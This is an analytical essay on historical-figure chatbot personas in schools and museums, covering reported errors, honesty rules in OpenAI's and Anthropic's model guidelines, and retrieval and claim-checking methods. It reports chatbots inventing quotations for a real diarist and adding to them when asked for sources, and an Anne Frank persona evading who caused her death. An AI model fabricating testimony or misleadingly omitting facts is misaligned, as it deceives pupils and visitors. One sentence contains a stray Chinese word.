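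Critics of a Harriet Tubman persona questioned whether it was true to her character and whether a company should simulate her at all, objections that don't depend on any false statement about her life. In July 2023, the Washington Post published an "interview" with Tubman, conducted through Khanmigo, a teaching tool from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. 21Ninety reported on the controversy that followed. Black Enterprise's *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence* argued that, because of programming limits, the avatars did not portray their subjects accurately. It also reported that many Black users were horrified by the whole idea.

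Khanmigo's developers had also set its figures not to comment on events after their lifetimes. When a reporter for KTVZ, an Oregon television station, asked the Einstein persona about the film *Oppenheimer*, it declined to discuss how accurately the film portrayed him. A product can therefore limit its figures to what they could have known and still imitate them poorly. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has defended the Tubman persona, arguing that an imperfect tool is better than none.

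A different Tubman persona, on the chat site Character.ai, opened by saying she was born in 1922. The real Tubman was born in 1822 and died in 1913. Teaching WAC with AI's *Harriet Tubman Chat Transcript* calls the date a likely typo and notes that the site is crowd-driven. If a user typed the date into the character's greeting, the error is evidence about the site's checking rather than about language models, though a pupil would read a false birth date either way.

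In 2025, the Anne Frank persona on SchoolAI, a classroom platform, would not name the Nazis as responsible for her death, and replied with lines such as "Instead of focusing on blame". This omission is worse than the Lamarr chatbot's vagueness, because who was responsible is the central fact about how she died. Less seriously, an Anne Frank persona on the app Hello History described puberty in hiding as "a profoundly unique and trying experience", which is accurate enough but sounds nothing like the diary.

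The Goebbels persona's apologies and the Anne Frank persona's forgiveness may have the same cause. Developers train models to avoid hateful or inflammatory language, and a model speaking as a Nazi or a victim of the Nazis may default to conciliatory answers. An ordinary assistant asked who was responsible for Anne Frank's death would very likely say the Nazis, so the persona may well explain the Anne Frank persona's answer. But nobody reports having asked the same model the question without the persona.

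### What has changed by 2026

Persona products for schools now give teachers more control. Educators Technology's *AI Chatbots in the History Classroom* (2025), a guide for teachers, recommends SchoolAI, Hello History and Hello History's sister product Humy. The guide describes SchoolAI as a teacher-controlled chat space with personas and guiding questions. In one suggested exercise, pupils ask a Frederick Douglass persona two questions about abolition and save one claim to verify. The guide tells teachers to always have pupils check claims against at least one source that isn't AI, such as a textbook page or a museum's website.

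That advice implies that false answers are to be expected. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of how often these products' personas misstate facts about the people they portray, either in 2023 or with the models of 2026. Recent tests show that chatbots without a historical persona still invent testimony.

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes one such test. Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, had translated part of the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl, Setsuko S., for his teaching. The diary is not available online. In spring 2026, he asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944. Setsuko had never been there. She was at school in the Japanese countryside and wrote about a newspaper report of civilian suicides on the island.

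Google's Gemini Pro described her as a typist working in Saipan and said that the diary opened with the words "Now begins our cave life", a line that popular accounts attribute to an unidentified Japanese soldier. ChatGPT made up several lines of direct quotation. When Sand asked for sources, both added to their stories. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, correctly answered that there was no known public record of the diary.

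Sand's test used only one question, but it shows that a chatbot can write false first-person testimony for a real person without being told to play anyone. Most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, which may be why the chatbots placed Setsuko in it. Makhortykh reports that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, made a similar substitution when asked about the 1941 massacres at Liubar in Ukraine. It repeated details from the much better-known massacre at Babyn Yar. A chatbot playing an obscure person could easily give that person a famous person's experiences in the same way.

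*ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) describes an art installation in Vienna where five models narrated a game in which players travel back to 1936 to find out why a former student murdered the philosopher Moritz Schlick. The models usually named the right killer, Johann Nelböck, but they sometimes introduced people who had already died, such as the physicist Ernst Mach, or who had never existed. The study analysed 115 of the opening texts for their wording and sentiment, not their accuracy, so it gives no error rate.

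Jahrmann and colleagues' early trials are more relevant to long conversations with a persona. When players could type anything, the models tended to let every action succeed, and one researcher overthrew the Austrian government single-handedly in the game. Games with no set ending drifted further and further from the historical events. The team therefore limited players to four buttons and ten turns, limits that don't exist in an app where people can chat freely with Napoleon for an hour.

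### Whether users would notice

In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested how convincingly GPT-4 Turbo could imitate 112 public figures who had appeared on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions. Half were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. The model received an audience question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and had to answer as that person in about 200 words.

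In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated 520 real answers and 520 imitations. Nobody told them beforehand that AI had written any of the answers. Authenticity meant how likely it seemed that the named person had given the answer. An effect size of 0 would mean no overall preference, and 1 would mean every difference went the same way.

| Rated more authentic | Compared with | Effect size |
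|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Real answer, shown to different raters | 0.55 |
| Imitation | Real answer, shown side by side | 0.28 |
| Imitation, with the speaker's biography | Real answer, with the speaker's biography | 0.25 |
| Real answer | Real answer credited to a random other figure | 0.39 |

The comparison somewhat favoured the model because the panellists were speaking off the cuff on television. Herbold told 404 Media that the setting was "a bit unfair" as a test of coherence. As the last row shows, the raters marked answers down when the researchers credited them to the wrong person, so they had some sense of what a public figure would say, but it wasn't precise enough to tell the real answer from a fluent guess.

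Some imitations also misrepresented the speaker's views. Raters judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers. Herbold and colleagues read 50 of these and found that 13 took a different position from the real speaker, which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations did. How closely an imitation matched the real answer had almost no relation to how authentic it seemed.

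Raters did not use the clues in the wording. The real speakers used phrases like "I think" far more often, while the imitations used more abstract nouns and repeated more words from the question. Among raters who knew the speaker well, the preference for imitations was no longer statistically significant, but the ratings were distributed almost exactly as before. The loss of significance is probably due more to the smaller number of ratings than to any skill at spotting imitations.

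Participants weren't judging truth, so the study doesn't measure how well people notice fabrication, but it suggests that sounding right is a poor guide. Someone talking to a Curie persona has never heard her interviewed on television, and so has even less to go on than these raters. However, a museum visitor usually knows that a machine is talking, and may be more careful as a result. More than 85% of the participants wanted any use of AI in debates to be disclosed, but the study did not test whether disclosure helps people catch errors.

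Even friends can find it hard to tell a model's imitation from the real person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that imitated one researcher in text chats, with access to ten years of the researcher's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the researcher and the model at the same time, and 13 identified the real person, too few to rule out guessing in a sample that small. The conversations were about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions, so participants had little chance to catch the model inventing something about the researcher's life.

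### What pupils learn from them

No classroom study appears to have measured what pupils believed about a historical person after talking to a persona. The closest studies suggest that pupils' enthusiasm is a poor indicator of those beliefs.

*Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026) compared chatbots with web search in computing lessons. Pupils trusted the chatbots more than ordinary search results. One chatbot, Aida, gave fixed responses, which were more accurate than ChatGPT's and contained less irrelevant material. Pupils generally disliked Aida because its conversations were rigid. Neither chatbot played a character, but the choice between them resembles the one between Lars and Erik.

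Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mirroring the Past*, measured learning directly, using recorded videos instead of a chatbot. Thirty-six adults watched two videos about the Wubeiling culture, which existed more than 3,000 years ago in what is now Shenzhen, China. The narrator had the viewer's own face and voice in one video and was a stranger in the other. Viewers felt closer to the Wubeiling people and more absorbed when the narrator looked and sounded like them, but they averaged 56.4 on the quiz afterwards, compared with 63.5 with the stranger. One viewer said, "I remember the visuals, but I don't remember what it actually talked about." Novelty may account for much of this, and a narrator with the viewer's face is more distracting than a typical persona.

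In an experiment with 1,912 people, GPT-4o's summaries of two historical events were factually accurate, but their framing still influenced readers' social and political opinions. A persona that softens or omits parts of the historical figure's life could do the same.

Historians object to more than the number of errors. Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, told Popular Science that ChatGPT hides where its knowledge comes from, which weakens people's understanding of how we know about the past. "There are histories. There is no one narrative," she said. A persona seems especially open to this objection because it speaks as an eyewitness, who isn't expected to cite sources. In an October 2025 Education Week article, the Digital Inquiry Group, which develops history lessons based on original documents, argued that pupils should learn to grapple with complexity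 and that AI "is designed to avoid it".

Teachers who use these tools mostly say they do so to motivate pupils. Heather Brown, who teaches at an elementary school in Illinois and hated history as a child, told Education Week in July 2025 that she wanted pupils to be excited by it. She added AI to an assignment in which pupils research a historical figure and dress up as them. Some teachers also make the persona's unreliability part of the lesson. In one middle-school assignment, pupils still learning English questioned a persona of a historical figure in Spanish, researched the person and then judged how reliable the answers had been. Teachers' notes and classroom observations suggest that more pupils took part, but they don't show how many of the false answers the pupils caught.

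This kind of exercise partly answers the historians' objection, because pupils treat the persona as a source to question. It works only if they check what the persona says, and a museum visitor with five minutes at a screen probably won't.

Makhortykh thinks conversations with people from the past may also have benefits, such as fostering empathy. But one example in the UNESCO report, the USC Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony, has a much safer design. Visitors question a Holocaust survivor on a screen, and the software chooses the best match from the survivor's recorded replies. The reply may not fit the question, but the software can't invent a sentence. The person has to be recorded while alive, so the method can't be used for Curie or Darwin.

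## When staying in character conflicts with telling the truth

A recording of a survivor can only replay earlier answers, but a model playing Darwin has to respond to whatever a visitor asks. The reply that suits Darwin is often also true, but whether it is depends mostly on the kind of question.

### Which questions create a conflict

The in-character answer to a question about a recorded fact of the person's life is nearly always the true one. Beethoven knew who taught him the violin, so a persona that credits his friend Karl Amenda is both wrong and out of character. The rare exceptions occur when people are wrong about themselves. Beethoven was baptized in December 1770, but for years he believed he had been born in 1772, so a faithful persona would insist on the wrong year.

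Unrecorded details are harder to handle. The real Marie Curie knew her favourite food, so "I don't know" is out of character, but any dish the model names is a guess. Staying in character therefore encourages invention but doesn't require it, because people can also decline to answer. Curie disliked reporters' questions about her private life, so a persona that declined the question and talked about radium instead would be true to her without saying anything false. It might also frustrate visitors, as Lars did in Copenhagen.

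When a question concerns an event after the character's lifetime, staying in character means not answering it. If a Marilyn Monroe persona doesn't know who the 41st president was, the user gets no answer but isn't told anything false, so the conflict is between fidelity and usefulness. Bai and colleagues compare such questions with a request to draw a unicorn with two horns. That request is impossible as worded, because a unicorn has one horn by definition. The Monroe question can be answered, but the user hasn't specified how much Monroe should know. A developer can specify this in advance, although the stricter prompt that tried to do so made models less accurate on the questions they still answered.

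Staying in character can require a model to state a falsehood that the person sincerely believed, such as the existence of the aether. It can also require the model to repeat a lie. In May 1973, Richard Nixon publicly denied any part in covering up the Watergate break-in, the burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters the year before. He had already approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation, as a tape released in August 1974 showed. A model playing Nixon in 1973 has to deny his part in the cover-up to stay in character. A model playing him in 1977 could concede more, since by then Nixon had admitted letting the country down, but he still denied committing a crime.

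Nixon's denial is arguably more dangerous to a pupil than a belief in the aether. Nixon chose his words to mislead, and a good impersonation would repeat them without the evidence that exposed him. Engstrøm and Løvlie suggest having visitors argue with a persona of this kind, a factory owner who defends the conditions in his factory. That could work well because most visitors can see for themselves that the conditions were bad, whereas nobody can tell from Nixon's denial that a tape contradicts it.

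### Four ways for Darwin to explain heredity

Suppose a museum sets its Darwin persona in early 1882, shortly before his death that April, and a visitor asks why children resemble their parents. Darwin had published an answer, pangenesis, in 1868. He proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Gemmules don't exist, and children instead inherit genes, which are made of DNA. Biologists largely overlooked Mendel's experiments, which founded genetics, until 1900.

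The persona could reply in at least four ways:

| Reply | What the visitor might hear |
|---|---|
| Answer or invent in character | "Every part of the body throws off minute gemmules, which pass from parent to child." |
| Admit ignorance in character | "I fear the laws of inheritance are still largely unknown to us." |
| Answer in character with a marked note | The gemmule answer, then a note in another voice: "Gemmules do not exist. Children inherit genes." |
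| Step out of the role | "Darwin did not know this, so I will answer as an AI. Children inherit genes from both parents." |

The plain gemmule answer suits a visitor who wants to know what Darwin thought, but it gives someone who wants to understand heredity a false theory, in which changes acquired during a parent's life can pass to the children. The model might also invent a breeding experiment by Darwin to support the theory.

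A Darwin persona that presents pangenesis as settled science misrepresents Darwin as well as heredity. Darwin called the theory a provisional hypothesis. In 1871 his cousin Francis Galton reported a test of it, in which he transfused blood between rabbits of different colours and then bred them. The offspring showed no sign of the foreign gemmules, the particles that Darwin had proposed as carriers of heredity. Darwin objected that he had never said gemmules travelled in the blood, but he knew that the theory was in doubt.

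A model playing Darwin can say that it doesn't know how inheritance works, and this answer has better historical support than one might expect. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the laws governing inheritance were "quite unknown". The answer contains no falsehood, but it leaves out both genes and gemmules, the particles Darwin later proposed to explain inheritance. If the persona denies having any theory, the答案 is false about Darwin's life. A better answer would call the laws mostly unknown and offer gemmules as a guess. This is closer to Darwin's views and less misleading, though it still omits the modern explanation.

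The marked note gives that explanation while keeping Darwin's own. It weakens the illusion somewhat, and a talking mannequin would need a second voice for it. Someone also has to decide which lines need a note. If the model decides, it can miss some, and visitors may then trust an unmarked falsehood more than they would without any notes. Notes work best for period beliefs, where the correct answer is known. If a visitor asks about Curie's favourite food, the model could only add that no record of it survives, and a conversation full of personal questions would need such a note after almost every reply. Nobody appears to have tested whether visitors read or remember these notes.

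Stepping out of the role gives the clearest account of genes, but it interrupts the visitor's conversation with Darwin. If the model does this for every scientific question, the persona has little point. Stepping out makes most sense when someone may act on the answer. Darwin married his first cousin and worried about their children's health, so a visitor might well ask the persona whether cousins can safely have children. A visitor who is thinking of marrying a cousin needs current medical information, and a Victorian's opinion could do harm.

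The model could also compromise by playing a Darwin who knows what happened after 1882 and explains DNA in the first person. The biology would be right, but a pupil couldn't tell which ideas were Darwin's.

No single type of reply works for every question. If a developer applies one rule to the whole persona, the model will either make up details, such as what Curie ate, or refuse to discuss relevant subjects, such as heredity when it is playing Darwin.

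### Whether a false line in a role is dishonest

When a model playing Darwin says without a caveat that gemmules carry heredity, the answer is a fabrication, whether or not it counts as a lie. The distinction matters because developers train models not to lie. If they counted all role-play as lying, they would have to forbid the Darwin persona, but exempting all role-play would leave them no objection to a persona that misleads children.

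In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that everything a chatbot says is best thought of as role-play, including what it says as a helpful assistant. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model may never settle on one. It keeps its answers consistent with each other, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object. A model playing Curie could likewise change what she ate for breakfast if a visitor regenerated its answer.

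Lying, as people usually understand it, requires someone who believes one thing and says another. By that definition, a model that denies the Watergate cover-up as Nixon is playing a liar rather than lying on its own behalf. Shanahan and colleagues contrast deception in a role with innocent mistakes, such as a model trained in 2021 naming France as football world champions because Argentina's 2022 victory came after its training. They also recognize that an act can do the same damage when a model is only playing a part.

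Another approach distinguishes sincere from performative assertions by what the speaker and listener both understand. In a sincere assertion, the speaker presents a claim as their own view, while in a performative one, both people know the speaker isn't doing that. An actor playing Nixon isn't lying when he delivers a false line, because the audience knows he is acting.

Von Klinski and colleagues make the opposite choice in their work on lie detectors, defining a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model believes as its default assistant, even if it is exactly what the persona would say. To establish that belief, they asked the assistant each question five times. They accept that a persona's false statements aren't clear cases of deception, but they count them as lies for safety reasons, because the user sees the same false content whatever caused the model to produce it.

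These accounts lead to different conclusions when a pupil treats the persona as a factual source. A twelve-year-old whose homework is to find out why children resemble their parents might ask a Darwin persona on the school's learning platform, hear about gemmules and copy the answer down.

Shanahan and colleagues' account describes what the model did but doesn't settle whether anyone misled the pupil. If the model was only playing a part, whoever put that part in a science lesson seems responsible.

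A line spoken in character is a performative assertion rather than a sincere one only if the listener understands it as a performance, and this pupil doesn't. The pupil may know that Darwin is dead and that a computer is talking, and still assume that software provided by the school gets the science right. This problem is much worse with Darwin than with a wizard from *Harry Potter*, because schools and museums offer historical personas as a way to learn about real people.

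Von Klinski and colleagues' definition also counts the gemmule answer as a lie, and applying it doesn't require knowing what the pupil understood. That makes it useful for monitoring software, which can't identify the reader. But it still counts the same answer as a lie when a historian of science asks for Darwin's theory knowing that it is wrong. It also misses most invented details. The ordinary assistant has no settled belief about what Curie ate for breakfast, so an invented breakfast doesn't contradict its beliefs, though it can still end up in a pupil's essay.

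The test of mutual understanding therefore seems the best of the three for judging honesty. It distinguishes the historian from the pupil, and it covers both the breakfast and the gemmules. In practice, though, a model often can't tell whether it is talking to a historian or a pupil.

People who deploy a persona can address this problem by making the performance obvious. Engstrøm and Løvlie suggest borrowing the unreliable narrator from novels and films, so that visitors notice for themselves that they shouldn't believe everything the persona says. They also suggest displaying an object whose purpose scholars dispute and having several personas give rival explanations of it. Visitors who hear two confident but incompatible accounts have a reason to doubt both, which they would lack if they heard only one persona, such as Darwin.

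### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version defined lying to include both intentionally untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding (OpenAI, 2025). A Thomas Jefferson persona that deliberately left out the people he enslaved could count as lying under this definition, even if everything it said was true.

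Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Developers and users could override the rule against lying only with explicit instructions. The advice to express uncertainty was a weaker "guideline", which context alone could override, just as a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A prompt to play a self-assured general might therefore lead the model to drop its usual hedges without being asked to.

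OpenAI made an exception to its accuracy rule for cases where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", and gave role-play as an example. The Spec's example for a similar point about lying is a user who wants made-up statistics for a satirical article. That user knows the statistics are false because they asked for them. In a museum, the developer asks for the persona, so a visitor who hears it may not know when it says something false.

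Two other examples in the Spec are closer to that situation. In one, a developer doesn't want users to know that a bot called Fred runs on GPT-4, and the bot deflects when a user asks. In the other, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI wants the model to comply in both cases and relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who mislead people. By the same reasoning, a model would probably play Nixon as instructed, and the museum would be responsible for what its visitors believed as a result.

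The exception for role-play seems too broad for historical personas. It doesn't distinguish errors that a role requires, such as a Victorian's belief in the aether, from errors that no role requires, such as a wrong date for one of Hedy Lamarr's films. OpenAI also told models to leave out inessential details they are unsure of. That would keep invented details about Curie's breakfast out of an answer about her research, but it doesn't help when the visitor asks about her breakfast.

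One of the Spec's examples involves a historical figure, though not as a persona. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply describes Soviet industrialisation and mentions that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. This mention works much like a marked note, except that the whole reply is in the assistant's voice. A model speaking as Stalin would have to break character to add it.

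OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance seems to fit a question that assumes Amenda taught Beethoven the violin, a mistake Beethoven would also correct.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced its reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is straightforward when a model speaks as itself but less so when it speaks as Curie, who knew details of her daily life that the model doesn't. The new version also explains how a model should use context to work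 out what people want. If a pupil talking to a Darwin persona mentions homework, the model could reasonably infer that they need today's biology as well as Darwin's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Explicit instructions can still override rules at the same level as the 2025 rule against lying. The treatment of role-play has therefore probably changed little in substance, though the wording may differ. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. A historical persona in a classroom is a difficult case because the person who wrote the prompt is usually not the person who might be misled.

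Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, but its honesty standard applies only to sincere assertions. Role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, and neither does answering within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. Developers can have Claude take on a persona, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. That emphasis presumably leaves more to Claude's judgement when it plays a historical figure such as Darwin.

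The exemption clearly covers an adult who asks Claude to play Darwin. It less clearly covers a pupil using a persona that a teacher or company set up, because the framework may be obvious to the teacher but not to the pupil. The protection for sincere questions concerns whether the speaker is an AI, and a pupil who knows they are talking to an AI can still believe in gemmules, the particles Darwin wrongly thought carried heredity.

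A natural extension would be to treat "Is that really true?" as sincere whenever the pupil seems to mean it. The persona could then concede the point in character or step out of the role for a sentence, but it could not insist that gemmules exist. Developers would have to check that their persona does this, because the character-trained Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues tested usually defended its period beliefs.

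## Grounding the persona in sources when it answers

A model playing a historical figure can correct a mistake only if it has the right fact, and it may never have learned many facts about that person's life. Developers can supply these facts by giving the model relevant documents along with each question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation or retrieval, doesn't change the model, so a museum can correct its persona by correcting the documents.

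### From a question to a sourced answer

Suppose a museum builds a Darwin persona on his letters and a biography. Before any visitor arrives, software splits these texts into passages of a few paragraphs and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a visitor asks whether Darwin worried about his children's health, the software converts the question into an embedding too and compares it with those of the passages, usually by cosine similarity. It adds the closest few passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write a reply in Darwin's voice.

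Embeddings can miss a rare name or a technical term, so some systems also search for matching words. *Voices from the Past* (Du, 2025) describes one such system, HistFig, which merges both kinds of search. Students at Lingnan University in Hong Kong use it to question Sun Yat-sen, Mao Zedong and other figures from Chinese history. *AI Founding Fathers* (2025) describes another safeguard, labeling every passage with its author's name so that a search for Alexander Hamilton's views returns only his own writings. A collection of Darwin's correspondence would need such labels because other people wrote many of the letters.

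### Errors that survive retrieval

The search may return a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, studied retrieval for historical research and found a rank correlation of only 0.275 between a passage's similarity score and its relevance as judged by a language model. When they searched with terms from the 1970s, they got no passages from the 1950s. Visitors also use modern words, and might ask Darwin about "genetics", a term that dates from 1905.

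Sometimes the collection doesn't contain the answer. HistFig's persona of the scholar Gu Hongming could not properly discuss his friendship with the educator Cai Yuanpei because nobody had uploaded the relevant letters, so the model fell back on generic assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, gives similar causes for false claims that occur despite retrieval, including passages on the right topic that lack the necessary fact and documents that contradict each other. It cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33%.

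Even with the right passages, a model can add things that aren't in them. In *Speaking with the Past*, DaCosta (2025) used GPT-4o to build a persona of Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, from Lister's writings, a biography and later historical articles. DaCosta asked it the same 14 questions in five separate sessions. The persona gave the right birth date and said it had never heard of penicillin. But when asked about its birth, it also called Lister's mother "a woman of quiet strength and gentle culture" and described his birthplace as "not yet absorbed by" London, a description only possible with hindsight. DaCosta alone rated the answers, on a scale from low to high, so the study gives no fabrication rate.

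A persona can also repeat a biographer's interpretation as if it were a memory. In their 2011 biography of Vincent van Gogh, Steven Naifeh and Gregory White Smith argue that someone else probably shot him by accident, while the Van Gogh Museum maintains that he killed himself. A persona that draws on the book might say "I did not shoot myself" without giving the argument that the book's readers can weigh. Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, likewise conclude that retrieval changes an answer's perspective rather than neutrally adding facts.

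### Van Gogh's 1,774 memories

In *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025) built a persona of Van Gogh from the same biography and 863 letters he wrote or received. A language model rewrote each piece of text as a scene with a first-person monologue. Another pass added the date, place, people involved, emotions and a one-sentence summary. This produced 1,774 "memories".

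When a visitor asks a question, the system searches the short summaries, which resemble the question more closely than the full monologues do. It then gives the model the monologues for the best matches, usually three. In parallel, it searches the current conversation so that the persona can refer to earlier remarks. Because the slow rewriting happens in advance, preparing a prompt takes only 0.52 seconds on average.

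Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola compared this system with ordinary retrieval from the original texts. They used GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to 33 questions. For answers to 60 other questions, they used an automated measure to estimate what share of the claims the retrieved text supported.

| Model | Memory system preferred | Ordinary retrieval preferred | Tie | Claims supported, memory system | Claims supported, ordinary retrieval |
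|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 76% | 66% |
| GPT-3 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 36% | 19% |

The memories helped the weaker models most, probably because GPT-4 already knew a lot about Van Gogh. But even with GPT-4, more than a quarter of the claims had no support in the retrieved memories.

The support score is also a poor measure of truth here, because a language model wrote the memories. In one source text, Theo urges his brother to moderate his painting pace in the summer of 1888. In the memory the model wrote from it, Vincent asks, "But how can I deny the fervor that fuels my existence?" If the persona repeats that line to a visitor, the line counts as supported, although the source contains no such remark.

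Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that they did not systematically measure factual accuracy. They manually reviewed the memories, found 14 with dates outside Van Gogh's lifetime, and suggest that the error rate is below 1%. That seems too optimistic, because this check would miss a memory assigned to the wrong year of his life. Encouragingly, when they asked about a date on which nothing notable had happened, the persona said it had no specific memory of it, but they tried only one such question.

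### Checking each claim before the reply

A system can also check the model's draft before anyone sees it. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, RoleFact. The model drafts a reply from a character profile and retrieved passages, then splits the draft into single claims. RoleFact keeps any claim that the passages support. It prompts the model several times to judge whether each remaining claim is true of the character's story, and keeps the claim only if the share of "yes" answers reaches a threshold. The model then rewrites the reply without the rejected claims. Sadeq and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 after trying different values on a separate set of questions.

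Suppose a draft answer from a Beethoven persona includes the false claim that Karl Amenda taught him the violin, which Llama 3 8B accepted in an earlier test. If no retrieved passage supports the claim, RoleFact prompts the model five times to judge whether it is true. If two of the five answers are yes, the claim scores 0.4 and RoleFact removes it. Three yes answers would have been enough to keep it.

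Chance matters with so few checks. If the model has a 40% chance of answering yes each time, the false claim will get at least three yeses out of five about 32% of the time. With 25 checks, it would reach the same proportion only about 3% of the time. But more checks don't help when the model is consistently wrong. A model that has learned the popular myth that Van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime may answer yes every time.

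Sadeq and colleagues tested RoleFact on a dataset of more than 2,000 characters and 72,000 interviews, built mostly from film scripts and plays. In 18,000 of the interviews, the questions are adversarial, designed to draw a character into someone else's story. One question assumes that Anakin Skywalker, a *Star Wars* character, was friends with Spock, who belongs to *Star Trek*, and asks what effect this had on Anakin's choices. With ordinary retrieval, the model called Spock "a wise mentor", but with RoleFact it denied knowing him and named Anakin's real mentor, Obi-Wan Kenobi.

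On the adversarial questions, RoleFact raised GPT-3.5's factual precision, the share of its claims that the story supports, from 61% to 72%. Sadeq and colleagues report this as an 18% improvement, which is relative, and 28% of the claims remain unsupported. They also report a 44% cut in "temporal hallucination", meaning claims that reveal events from later in the story, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies when the questions concerned a particular scene. Many such claims are true of the story, so this cut is weak evidence about fabrication.

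RoleFact gave fuller replies because it used the model's own knowledge. A stricter version told the model to remove everything the retrieved passages did not support. Its replies to the adversarial questions had 2.8 supported claims each, compared with 3.7 for RoleFact. The stricter version also had lower precision, at 65%, perhaps because it rewrote each reply as a whole and missed some unsupported claims. Human raters scored its imitation of the character's speech 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for RoleFact.

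All of these characters are fictional, so a script is enough to show whether most claims about them are true. A claim about Marie Curie might be true even if RoleFact found no support for it and removed it, though a museum would probably accept losing some true claims.

Later work on fictional characters has focused on controlling what the model receives. Like TimeChara's remedy, Tang and colleagues' 2026 system limits what the search can return. Without such a limit, retrieval can make a model worse at declining questions beyond a character's knowledge. The model correctly declined 38.2% of these questions with no retrieval and 10.0% when it could search the whole novel.

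*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) describes suspects who sometimes have to lie to the player. When the model improvised the lies, 17.8% of replies contained at least one critical hallucination, a category that includes breaking character but not harmless inventions about a character's unwritten background. Telling the model exactly which false statement to make greatly reduced the unplanned claims. A museum could similarly write out the exact facts for subjects where an error or omission would matter most, such as who was responsible for Anne Frank's death.

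### A talking Roosevelt

*The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre et al., 2026) describes a life-size Theodore Roosevelt persona on an LED wall at his presidential library in North Dakota. The paper reports that the persona spoke with nearly 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks, in July. The library's digital archive has about 300,000 records, and the persona uses a part that curators have reviewed.

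Roosevelt died in 1919, so the archive has nothing on many subjects visitors raise. When someone asks about social media, a model picks a related theme from Roosevelt's time, here reaching the public directly. It also chooses one of 108 prepared stories and searches the archive for evidence. The persona then answers by comparison with its era, so it can give a relevant answer without claiming to know about the internet.

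An example from Wang and colleagues shows that a persona can still make errors after retrieving relevant sources. The system retrieved passages about Roosevelt's use of the presidency as a "bully pulpit", his phrase for an excellent platform. The persona then said, "In my day the newspapers were my bully pulpit". Newspapers did carry his message, but he used the phrase to describe the presidency. The error is small, but someone who learned the phrase from this exhibit would misunderstand it.

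The exhibit has no step that removes unsupported claims before Roosevelt speaks. A second model reviews his lines for safety as he says them, but by default it doesn't intervene, because the designers decided that no safety check should ever make him stall. The median wait for an answer is 2.55 seconds. For a draft with six claims, three of them supported by the passages, RoleFact would need about 24 model calls, including drafting, rewriting and five checks on each of the other three claims. Many of these calls could run at the same time, but the persona couldn't start speaking until they had all finished.

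Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how faithful the persona is to the historical record or how often it commits anachronisms. Their evidence comes from usage logs and observation, and visitor counts don't measure accuracy.

### Showing sources and marking inventions

The clearest figures from 2026 on restricting a model to its sources come from customer support, where no persona is involved. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that the retrieved articles don't support. Ordinary retrieval produced such answers 4.8% to 6.2% of the time. The rate fell below 0.1% when the full system made the model rely on the retrieved articles and suppress its own knowledge. A language model graded the answers, so the exact rate may be off. It would be hard for a historical persona to match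 that rate without declining many questions, because sources such as Roosevelt's letters weren't written to answer users' questions the way support articles are.

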